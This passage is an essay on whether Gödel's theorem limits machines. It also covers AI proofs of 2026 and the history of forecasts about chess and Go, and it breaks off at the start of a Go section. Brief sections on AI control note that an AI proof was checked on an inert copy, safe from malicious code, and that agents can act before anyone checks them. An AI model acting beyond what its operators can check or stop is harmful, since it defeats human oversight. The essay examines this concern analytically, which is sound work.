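Lucas wrote that, thanks to Gödel's theorem, the mind always has the last word. He could have used Turing's related theorem that no machine can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. In a retrospect also called *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 2003), he explained that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies directly to machines, but that Gödel's gave him something more because it raises questions of truth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas is right, the mind is not a computer, and nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a person, even in principle.

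### Replies to Lucas

Turing had addressed the objection in his 1950 paper, eleven years before Lucas published. He agreed that every machine must get some questions wrong or fail to answer them. But he argued that a person who outdoes one machine on such a question has beaten only that machine, not all machines at once, and another machine may be able to answer it. Turing was disputing the move from step 4 to step 5, from one machine to every machine. Lucas replied that he did not need to beat them all at once. Someone who thinks the mind is a machine must think it is some particular machine, and Lucas would refute whichever one they named. That seems a fair answer, provided he can see that *G* is true each time.

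The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had already denied this in *Minds and Machines* (1960), a reply to an earlier version of the argument. A mathematician can prove only that if the system is consistent, then *G*, and the machine can prove that too. To assert *G* outright, as step 3 requires, the mathematician must also know that the system is consistent, and Putnam saw no reason to expect anyone to know this about a system as complicated as a mind.

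In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), Paul Benacerraf examined how much of the argument survives Putnam's objection. He suggested that a person may be a machine but be unable to discover which one, or to recognise its program as consistent. This would be an interesting limit on self-knowledge, but it is compatible with minds being machines. David Lewis reached a similar result in *Lucas against Mechanism* (1969). He described the larger arithmetic a mind would have if it could add every true consistency statement, and agreed that no machine could produce all of it. But he argued that Lucas had not shown that he could produce all of it either, since Lucas would need a way to tell true consistency statements from false ones.

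Lucas tried to put the burden on his opponent, who must say whether the proposed machine is consistent. If the opponent says no, the machine is a hopeless model of a mind, because an inconsistent formal system proves every sentence, including 2 + 2 = 5. If the opponent says yes, Lucas takes their word for it and derives *G*. But Lucas then knows *G* only because somebody has told him Con(*F*), and the machine could derive *G* from the same information. If Lucas objects that a machine with an extra axiom is a different machine, then a person with an extra piece of information has changed in the same way.

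Another objection is that people are inconsistent. If so, a machine that reproduced everything a person believes would also be inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem, which applies only to consistent systems, would not limit it. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people drop when they notice them. But a designer can build a machine that works the same way, producing conjectures and withdrawing some of them, without accepting everything that follows from a contradiction. Turing had said in a 1947 lecture that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent.

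*Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas by the philosopher C. H. Whiteley, called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". The sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" illustrates Whiteley's point. Everybody except Lucas can assert it without contradiction and see that it is true. Nobody would conclude from this that Lucas has an inferior mind, and the machine's inability to prove *G* looks like much the same limitation.

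Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist also at Oxford, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he gave a version that does not rely on an opponent's assurance. Suppose a mathematician's reliable methods are exactly those of a formal system *F*, and let *F*′ be *F* plus the statement "my methods are *F*".

1. The mathematician trusts these methods, so, on the supposition that they are *F*, everything that *F*′ proves is true.
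2. Then *F*′ is consistent, and its Gödel sentence is true.
3. The mathematician has just established that sentence using only their own methods and the supposition, which are the resources of *F*′.
4. But *F*′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, so the supposition is false.

The philosopher David Chalmers objected in 1995 that the contradiction comes from the argument's first assumption, that mathematicians can be certain their own methods are sound. That certainty leads any reasoner into contradiction, whether or not it is a machine, so Penrose may have shown that nobody can have it. Penrose answered that individual mathematicians make mistakes but can correct them by standards they share, and that his argument concerns what those standards establish beyond doubt.

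Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, thought his axioms were secure until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Penrose would point out that logicians corrected the mistake, but Frege had not been able to see whether his own system was consistent. The argument depends on minds being able to judge consistency reliably for systems far more complicated than Frege's. On balance, the critics are right that Gödel's theorem does not show that a mind can outdo every machine.

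### The prediction about insight

Arguments like Penrose's led some people to expect that computers would calculate and check but would lack the insight to find new mathematics. This doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem. A machine can list every proof in a formal system in order of length, so it will eventually prove any statement that can be proved in that system. Gödel's theorem rules out only the statements that can't. Listing proofs blindly would take absurdly long to produce anything interesting, so the practical issue is how well machines search, which Gödel's theorem doesn't address.

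The expectation could therefore be true even though the argument for it fails, and for a long time it fitted the facts. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem in 1976, they devised the strategy and the computer worked through the cases. Several results from 2026 are much harder to describe as a human strategy carried out by a computer.

#### The unit distance conjecture

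In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives slightly more, *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) for some constant *C*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that the exponent must approach 1 as *n* grows. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

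*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), by nine mathematicians including Sawin, explains how the proof works and why people had missed it. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Replacing these with another fixed number system is a natural step, but Sawin points out that it only gives Erdős's bound again, so there is no hint that the choice of system matters. The model instead used an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated systems while keeping the primes involved fixed. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the complexity, but he found the idea "very scary" and made no progress.

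People chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems on which OpenAI was testing the model. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), one person ran the model, two others verified the result, and the technical paper has no human co-author. The model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the exposition with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The outside mathematicians checked, simplified and generalised the argument. The human contribution to the discovery itself was the earlier literature, which supplied most of the tools.

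Experts disagree about whether the model showed insight. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new" (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). Arul Shankar, a number theorist among the nine, thought it had shown that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believed the same group of experts would have found a counterexample with similar effort if someone had assembled them to look for one. She added that the announcement leaves out all the times AI has produced a supposed proof that was wrong.

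The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers was relieved that the result was a disproof. He thought a machine might find a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it, and guessed that the disproof would need fairly few. But he doubted that anyone could now identify a mathematical ability that people have and AI lacks altogether. He thought any remaining difference was probably one of efficiency, and he did not expect that to last. This is a much weaker claim for human ability than the reserved-ability argument.

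#### The Jacobian conjecture

By July, a counterexample found with Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near each point. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map must undo the first. News of the counterexample came in "a tiny social media post", according to a headline in The Conversation cited in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

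A mathematician can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described the counterexample as extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force, so Gowers's picture of a machine getting lucky fits this case poorly. Humans' contributions included the problem itself and Tao's later explanation.

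#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. The function encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis would give the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. In August, Anthropic had an unreleased version of its model Claude work on the problem. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed to solve it but raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

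In October AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. Human experts unpacked that proof (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude. Alpöge is a number theorist and Harvard junior fellow who now works at Anthropic (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

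Alpöge contributed far more to this proof than anyone did to the discovery of the unit distance proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge describes setting the direction, which was to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and finding the right place to apply them. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested how long a certain chain of constructions should be, the step Alpöge expected to astonish mathematicians most. The result is strong evidence against the view that machines only calculate while people supply the ideas, though it does not show that Claude could have proved the hypothesis alone.

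#### The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

On 2 December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. An object called the class group measures how badly it fails, and in the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each possible class group should occur. According to Radar Digital, a team of AI agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems.

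None of these results conflicts with Gödel's theorem, since each has a proof or a checkable counterexample. They do refute the prediction that machines would lack mathematical insight, unless "insight" means something that doesn't affect what mathematics a machine can find. Someone could mean that, for example if they think insight requires consciousness, but then lacking insight would no longer be a reason to expect machines to fall short at anything.

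### Would a sound argument say anything about control?

Even if Lucas was right, and for every machine there is a sentence that people can see to be true and the machine cannot prove, the control step still looks hopeless. Knowing a truth of arithmetic that a machine cannot derive gives an operator no power to stop the machine. Lucas did not suggest otherwise. He was arguing that minds and machines are different, and he conceded that machines are superior to minds in some respects and that the question on which they fail is rather trivial.

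The argument could perhaps be connected to control by reading Con(*F*) as a prediction that a machine listing the theorems of *F* will never print a contradiction. If minds could always recognise such facts, people could foresee some of what machines will never do, which would be useful to an operator. But Lucas's argument does not supply this ability, because his opponent tells him at the start that the machine is consistent, and that is the only useful fact about its behaviour in their exchange. The argument also sets no time limit, so a mind that can always outdo a machine may still do so too late for Wiener's operator, who has to understand the machine before its effects become irreversible.

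Lucas also allowed in the original article that people might one day create something out of silicon with a mind of its own. Such a creation would not count as a machine in his sense, so his argument would put no limit on it. Someone worried about controlling very capable AI could therefore accept Lucas's proof and be no less worried.

We can learn more about control from how mathematicians handled the Riemann proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct within a day of its release. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the result. These checks ran on an inert copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files. Two of the checkers have been proved unable to accept a false proof, but only "relative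 to set theory". The mathematicians therefore relied on another system they already trusted, rather than simply seeing that the checkers' logic was sound, as Lucas thought minds could.

The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was certified long before anyone understood it. Alpöge released it before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page working guide written with the help of three AI systems, still leaves thirteen hypotheses without a full proof. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic working with Claude cut the formal proof to about 76,000 lines, and that version also passed the checks.

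Human understanding therefore fell behind the machine's performance, as Wiener had warned, but this did no harm because people knew exactly which statement the proof had to establish, and a proof does nothing while people examine it. An agent that sends messages or changes files may act before anyone has checked its work, and often nobody has specified exactly what would count as a correct result.

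## What was predicted about chess, and what happened?

People long treated chess as the clearest example of a skill that requires insight. It is a better subject for forecasts than mathematics because the rules are fixed and everyone can see who has won. Both believers and sceptics published forecasts, some with dates. These forecasts test the reserved-ability argument but provide little direct evidence about control.

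### The first forecasts

In an after-dinner speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion" within ten years (by November 1967) if the rules allowed it to compete. Simon and Newell published the speech as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a blog post about the speech, also quotes a broader prediction, with no deadline, that "in a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds.

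Simon had some reason to be confident. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recounted in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, that a program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a reduced board in 1956 and that another had played two passable amateur games on a full board in 1957. Newell, Shaw and Simon then wrote their own program, which lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960.

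In his 1960 article on automation, Wiener reported a more cautious estimate that chess machines might reach master strength in 10 to 25 years, or between 1970 and 1985.

Some strong players expected much less. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch chess master and psychologist, said of the programs in 1964, "I do not have much hope for substantial improvement in the future". Eliot Hearst, another master, wrote in 1967 that nothing since then would require de Groot to change his mind. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) quotes both.

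### Why Dreyfus expected chess to resist

Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, based his argument not only on disappointing results but also on a theory of what chess players do that computers cannot.

Dreyfus began with a transcript of a player thinking aloud, who notices that an opponent's rook is undefended and then works through ways to attack it. Dreyfus agreed that computers are good at "counting out", his term for going through possible moves and replies one at a time, but he wanted to know how the player had noticed the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions in choosing a move. Dreyfus thought this was too few for the player to have first checked every piece and all its defenders. In his view, the player had "zeroed in" on the rook before starting to count.

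Dreyfus explained zeroing in with the psychologist William James's idea of the fringe of consciousness. A person may become aware of a ticking clock only when it stops, so the ticking must have registered somehow beforehand. Dreyfus argued that a chess player similarly registers cues from all over the board without attending to them, and that these cues make one area seem promising or dangerous. In his view, the player sees the whole position first and then analyses part of it.

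Simon could answer that players do count their way to the rook, but unconsciously and with very good rules of thumb. Dreyfus asked why a player with a fast unconscious method of counting would abandon it on reaching the rook and continue with a slow, awkward, conscious version.

He also argued that chess programs would have trouble judging positions. A program has to score the positions it reaches, so its programmer must define what counts as danger. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, which side is attacking and whether a forced mate is available, and some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A complete definition would therefore be circular, and a crude one would make the program play poorly. He thought human players avoid the problem by making their idea of danger only as precise as the decision in front of them requires.

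Later research supports much of this as an account of people. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga 2007), an MIT thesis about Deep Blue, describes how de Groot asked players of different strengths to think aloud in 1938. Grandmasters examined better possibilities than the players just below them, but not more of them. The psychologist Neil Charness followed one Canadian player for nine years, from weak amateur to leading master, and found that the player had learned far more about chess but did no more extensive analysis.

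### What Dreyfus did and did not predict

Dreyfus wrote in his 1965 paper that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", referring to the programs of the day. Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* presented this as a prediction that no computer ever would, and Dreyfus complained that this was a distortion. He was still complaining when Hoekenga visited him in 2007. "That wasn't a philosophical claim," he told her. "That was a fact."

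Dreyfus was right about the sentence, but the rest of the paper contains forecasts that he could not disown as easily. He put chess and Go in a class of activities that digital computers could manage only to a small extent. He wrote that significant progress in this class would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", that the boundary of what programmers could achieve "is near", and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". He gave no dates, but he did predict that digital computers would not get much better at chess, and that prediction was wrong.

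He accepted that a machine might one day play well. He regarded the brain as a device that plays chess and saw no reason in principle why people could not build something sufficiently like it.

In 1967 Dreyfus played MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game, with his clause about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus conceded the defeat in his book five years later, calling himself "a rank amateur", but noted that MacHack had since lost every tournament game it played for two years. He wrote that the program seemed to have reached a point of saturation, and he still expected the limits of digital computers to hold chess programs back.

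### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who helped to lead AI research at MIT, had arranged the game. In his memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he described Dreyfus as "very roundly trounced" and then went through Dreyfus's arguments at length. The memo is rude throughout, but several of its objections are good.

Papert asked whether MacHack counted as a "significant development". If it did, Dreyfus's method had given a wrong answer, and nobody could say which of its other answers to trust. If it did not, because MacHack was no champion and did not think as people do, then Dreyfus was denying only that machines would be superhuman, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence had no reason to think they were deluded.

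Papert also rejected arguments based on how playing chess feels. He argued that a person's impression of how their mind works does not tell an engineer how a machine must work to get the same result. He added that this impression is not a good guide even to the brain, since a clear blue sky looks continuous although separate cells in the retina detect it.

Papert's most useful complaint was that Dreyfus never put numbers to anything. Dreyfus had said that a checkers program can explore all possibilities up to twenty moves ahead, but that the possibilities in chess grow too fast for this. Papert gave about 7 legal moves per position in checkers and about 30 in chess, so looking *n* moves ahead means considering roughly 7^*n* or 30^*n* sequences. Even with 5 moves per position, twenty moves of checkers would give 5^20, or about 95 trillion, sequences, which would take three years to explore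 at a million a second. So the checkers programs were not succeeding by exploring every possibility either, and the games differed only in degree. Papert thought a sensible critic would ask what happens when a computer has a thousand or a million times the capacity.

The two men also quarrelled about honesty. Dreyfus had accused Simon of giving the impression, in a 1962 article, that the chess forecast had nearly come true. Papert pointed out that the article was about rules that help people find checkmates, and that four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon described the existing programs as mediocre. Dreyfus had also quoted Wiener's 1959 remark that chess machines could follow textbook play into the middle game, but left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said that when the machines go wrong they "go very wrong and commit absurdities".

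Papert showed that Dreyfus had not found a limit, but this did not show that a machine champion was close, and Papert's own side judged that badly. According to Dreyfus, Papert defended Simon's forecast in November 1966, a year before its deadline, as a reasonable statement of a possible goal for the near future. Donald Michie, the leading AI researcher in Britain, went further in October 1968 and wrote that "today machines can play chess at championship level". Machines took nearly thirty more years to reach that level.

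### Levy's bet

Two months before Michie's article appeared, the Scottish chess champion David Levy bet Michie and the American computer scientist John McCarthy £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Others, including Papert, later added to the stakes.

This was a much better forecast than any of those above because it named the human player, the kind of contest and the date, and both sides stood to lose money. In August and September 1978 Levy, by then an international master, a rank below grandmaster, played Northwestern University's program Chess 4.7 in Toronto and won by 3½ to 1½. He said little about whether a computer would ever beat him, and in December 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University. His opponents had bet that a computer would beat him within ten years, and it took about 21.

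### How a machine wins by counting

Shannon had described two kinds of chess program around 1950. One examines every legal move to a fixed depth. The other uses rules of thumb to choose a few promising moves and looks further into those, more as a person would. Shannon thought the first kind was too slow to be practical, and for about twenty years most programmers agreed. Simon's programs were of the second kind. The IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* describes them as modelling "highly selective humanoid search" and contrasts them with later machines that used computing power to make up for a lack of chess knowledge.

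Simon and Dreyfus both thought that good chess required a human kind of selectiveness, but they disagreed about whether anyone could program it. The machines that won did so largely without this selectiveness.

Suppose, for example, that a machine can either take a pawn with its bishop or move a rook to an open file (a column free of pawns), and that the opponent has two replies to each move. An evaluation function scores each position from the machine's side, counting a pawn as 1 and a bishop as 3, with small bonuses for well-placed pieces.

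| Machine's move | Opponent's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop takes pawn | Develops a knight | +1.0 |
| Bishop takes pawn | Traps and wins the bishop | −2.0 |
| Rook to open file | Develops a knight | +0.3 |
| Rook to open file | Challenges the rook | +0.1 |

A program that looked only at its own move would take the pawn. A program that also looks at the opponent's reply assumes that the opponent will choose the one that is worst for the program. It therefore scores taking the pawn at −2.0 and moving the rook at +0.1, and moves the rook. Programmers call this rule minimax, because one side maximises the score and the other minimises it.

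This also avoids the circular definition of danger. Without being told that the bishop would be in danger on that square, the program plays out the capture and calculates a bad score. A longer search can substitute for a better definition, at least when the danger takes effect within the moves the program examines.

The difficulty is how fast the tree grows. With 30 legal moves at each turn, looking three moves ahead for each side means 30^6, or 729 million, positions. A technique called alpha-beta pruning reduces this without changing the answer. In the example, suppose the program examines the rook move first and finds that it is worth +0.1. It then looks at the bishop move and comes to the reply that wins the bishop. It can stop there, because the opponent will never allow the bishop move to be worth more than −2.0, whatever the other reply would bring. The program has scored three positions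 and skipped the fourth. If it always happened to look at the best moves first, it would need only about 2 × 30^3, or 54,000, positions in place of the 729 million. (Newell, Shaw and Simon's program was an early user of the technique, according to Hoekenga, so the optimists did help to build the method that won.)

Faster machines accounted for most of the remaining improvement. Belle, built at Bell Laboratories, had special circuits for chess and examined 160,000 positions a second by 1980. It became the first machine to reach master strength in the early 1980s, within the range that Wiener had reported. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second in 1997. With ideal pruning, Belle could look 9 single moves ahead in three minutes (counting each side's moves separately), and Deep Blue could look 13 ahead. A machine 1,250 times as fast thus gains about four moves. Dreyfus was right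 that exponential growth means each further move requires much more computation, but he did not allow for forty years of engineers building faster machines.

Deep Blue relied on human judgement about chess as well as calculation. Its evaluation function weighed up to 8,000 features of a position, most of which the IBM team had entered by hand with advice from grandmasters. A rook on an open file scored more than one behind an enemy pawn, and a central file counted for more than one at the edge. The machine also had a library of openings and a database of endings with five or fewer pieces. It lacked what Dreyfus thought indispensable, an awareness of the whole board that picks out the few moves worth considering.

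### Kasparov's matches

Garry Kasparov, world champion from 1985, played Deep Thought in 1989 and won both games. Afterwards he said that a computer that could beat the world champion could also "read the best books in the world", write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people, which he called "impossible".

Kasparov played Deep Thought's successor, Deep Blue, in Philadelphia in February 1996. Deep Blue won the first game, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning champion at normal playing speed. With its king under attack, it used two moves to capture a stray pawn, then defended its king just in time. In the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), the columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that no human player would have dared to do this, because no human could have been certain of having seen every possible line of play. Kasparov recovered and won the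 match 4–2, with three wins, two draws and one loss.

The rematch took place in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game and lost the second. The next three were draws. In the sixth he played an opening he had not used since 1982, made a move too early in a sequence he knew, and resigned after 19 moves. Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½.

The result is weak evidence of who was stronger. Six games is a short match, one of Kasparov's losses came from a slip of memory, and people following on the Internet found that he could have drawn the second game when he resigned it. He promised to tear the machine "to pieces" in a rematch, but IBM retired it. Later matches make the result look at most a few years premature. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz, a program running on an ordinary computer.

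### Playing to the machine's weaknesses

For about twenty years, strong players could beat machines that calculated better than they did, by choosing positions in which calculation did not help much. Levy pioneered this approach. In 1978 he played quiet, waiting moves against Chess 4.7, which drifted into bad positions because programs with nothing to attack tended to move their pieces aimlessly. He lost only the game in which he tried to beat it in an open fight. In 1984 he used the same approach against Cray Blitz, which ran on a supercomputer, and won all four games.

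The method exploits the limit on how far ahead a program searches, which programmers call the horizon. In the example above, looking one reply ahead was enough to reveal the trap. If the bishop had been lost only after twenty quiet moves, the program would have taken the pawn. So a player would block the centre with pawns, prepare an attack behind them, and perhaps offer a pawn that a program would be sure to accept.

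Kasparov did all this in the second game of the 1997 match. The position was closed by the machine's sixteenth move, and he later offered a pawn as bait. Deep Blue declined it and went on improving its position. Hoekenga reports that observers found this eerily human, and that Kasparov never recovered his confidence. He asked for printouts of the machine's analysis and hinted that a person had intervened, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

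The machine now searched further ahead, so a plan had to be longer for the machine to miss it. The IBM team had also spent the year between the matches adjusting the evaluation function, so that the machine rated sound positions highly even when its search found no concrete gain. Playing this way was also hard on Kasparov, who had to give up the lively chess he played best. In the sixth game he made a mistake in an opening he had chosen largely to avoid the machine's preparation.

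The approach still worked occasionally. In 2003 Kasparov won a game against the program X3D Fritz by closing the position completely, although the match ended 2–2. By the time Kramnik lost, it was no longer a dependable way for champions to win. It had already stopped working for Levy in 1989, five years after his clean sweep.

Programmers showed as much ingenuity in removing these weaknesses as players did in finding them, and the improvements to the machines accumulated faster. This is a problem for the pace argument, which counts human ingenuity as an advantage for the people facing the machine.

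### Did chess ever need intelligence?

When Shannon introduced his scheme for a chess program, he hoped that work on chess would help solve more important problems. In 1989, Kasparov treated the world championship as a test of nearly everything people can do. After 1997, few people still thought chess had been a good test of intelligence.

Daniel Hillis, a pioneer of parallel computing, wrote that supremacy at chess had proved not to be "such a definitive element of being human". The philosopher John Searle told Hoekenga that Deep Blue was "of zero philosophical or psychological interest". He said it had never played chess, any more than an abacus does sums, because it did not know what a knight or a rook was. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, thought the gap between people and machines was permanent because consciousness might depend on the materials of the brain. His colleague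 Drew McDermott was almost alone in calling the machine "a little bit intelligent", and he found the rush of reassuring articles odd.

The revision had started before the defeat. Time's *Can Machines Think?*, published after the 1996 match, called chess "a game of mechanical rules and finite options" and said that small talk was harder for a computer. It quoted an organiser of tournaments for humans as saying that nobody invites forklifts to weightlifting competitions.

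Even Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, said it was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way". Richard Korf, a computer scientist at UCLA, objected to such statements from IBM because the machine used techniques that AI researchers had developed over decades. He argued that if a method stops counting as AI once it works, the field will be left with only its failures.

Some of this was changing the test after a machine had passed it, but people had also learned that skill at chess did not bring other skills with it, contrary to Shannon's hopes and Kasparov's prediction. Kasparov had said that if a machine could beat the champion, it could write great plays. In 1997 a machine beat the champion but could not write a play of any kind. Searle and Dreyfus were somewhat consistent. Dreyfus had said all along that counting out alternatives was not how people think, and after 1997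 he said that the match had "no significance at all" for whether computers would become intelligent as people are.

Dreyfus could no longer maintain that good results depended on thinking as humans do. In 1965 he had argued that chess programs played badly, and would go on doing so, because they lacked fringe consciousness. By 1997 he could use that lack only to explain why their good play did not count. Only the first kind of claim can reassure someone worried about machines, because a limit on how a machine does something doesn't protect a person competing against it. Commentators who now looked to Go for a safer example were again relying on a claim about results.

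Krauthammer drew the opposite conclusion from nearly everyone else. He agreed that Deep Blue merely calculated, but thought that no one could tell its play in the second game from a human's, so it had passed a Turing test limited to chess. (In Turing's test, a questioner tries to tell a hidden machine from a hidden person.) He expected computers to acquire more general intelligence within decades and perhaps minds of their own within centuries. He wrote that such a machine "will grow ever beyond our control, even our understanding".

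Krauthammer's best evidence was a remark by Murray Campbell, one of the designers, about a particular move. The system searched billions of possibilities, Campbell said, and "you can never know for sure exactly why it did what it did". According to the Washington Examiner column, the machine might not even repeat a move in the same position, because its processors could exchange results in a slightly different order. The designers could not fully explain their own machine, which counts against the comforting form of the designer argument. But Krauthammer treated understanding and control as the same thing. Although Campbell's team could not explain every move, they chose when the machine played, changed its evaluation function when they disliked the results, and eventually retired it.

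Opponents can also read too much into what they do not understand. *Thinking Machines*, an article in the Science History Institute's magazine *Distillations*, describes a strange sacrifice in the first game of the 1997 match, which Kasparov took for either human interference or creativity. Campbell revealed years later that it was a glitch. The program had failed to settle on a best move, so a safeguard made it play one at random. Soon after the match, Kasparov put the machines' strengths to use by inventing a form of chess in which each player consults a computer.

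### How far out the forecasts were

Those who expected a computer champion soon were wrong by about three decades, a larger error than Kasparov's. The sceptics who made open-ended claims were also wrong, though this took longer to become clear. The two forecasts that held up, Wiener's and Levy's, each specified a level of play and a period of years.

| Forecast | Made in | What happened | Error |
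|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer is world champion within ten years | 1957, printed 1958 | Deep Blue beat the champion in May 1997 | About 29½ years too early |
| Wiener, reporting others: master strength in 10 to 25 years | 1960 | Belle reached it in the early 1980s | None |
| De Groot: little hope of substantial improvement | 1964 | Master strength in the early 1980s | No date given; wrong in under 20 years |
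| Dreyfus: no significant progress without a new kind of computer | 1965 | A digital computer beat the champion in 1997 | No date given; wrong in 32 years at most |
| Levy: no computer beats him in a match within ten years | 1968 | He won in 1978 and lost in 1989 | None; those who bet against him were about 11 years too early |
| Michie: machines already play at championship level | 1968 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 | About 29 years too early |
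| Kasparov: a computer cannot beat the world champion | 1989 | He lost to one in 1997 | "Impossible" lasted about 8 years |
| Kasparov: he would win a rematch with Deep Blue | 1997 | IBM retired the machine | Never tested |

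## Why was Go expected to hold out, and why did it not?

After Deep Blue, people who wanted a board game that needed human intuition could still point to Go. Its rules are simpler than those of chess. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Stones never move, but a player who occupies every empty point next to a connected group of enemy stones captures it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Players call a safe group alive and one that cannot avoid capture dead.

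### Why counting was not enough

Chess programs won by examining enormous numbers of positions, and Go has far more positions to examine. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), published eleven weeks after Kasparov's defeat, gave an average of 35 legal moves per turn in chess and about 200 in Go. Looking four moves ahead means examining 35^4, or about 1.5 million, positions in chess and 200^4, or 1.6 billion, in Go. Looking fourteen moves ahead, even with good pruning, requires examining about 60 billion positions in chess and 10,000 trillion in Go. At Deep Blue's speed, the chess search would take five minutes and the Go search about a year and a half.

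Faster computers alone would not have solved the problem, because a program also has to judge the positions it reaches. A chess program can do this roughly by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go, stones are worth something only if they are alive, and it may take a long sequence of moves to find out whether they are. One group's safety can also depend on its neighbours' safety, which depends in turn on the first group. Dreyfus's objection about circular definitions fits Go much better than chess, because a Go program could not resolve the circularity just by searching a few moves further.

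Strong players make these judgements at a glance and often cannot explain them. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described this in *The Mystery of Go* (1965), an article for New Scientist. An experienced player might like a move because it looks influential, or dislike it because it is too timid, but be unable to convince a beginner. This made Go an attractive example for the reserved-ability argument, because it was hard to see how anyone could program knowledge that players could not put into words.

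### Forecasts from 1965 to 2014

Good expected that a reasonable Go program would be even harder to write than a reasonable chess program. He gave no date, but he was right, since champions held out nineteen years longer in Go than in chess. He also wrote that a programmer would need to formalise the principles of good strategy "or to design a learning programme". For decades, the leading Go programmers mostly tried to formalise the principles.

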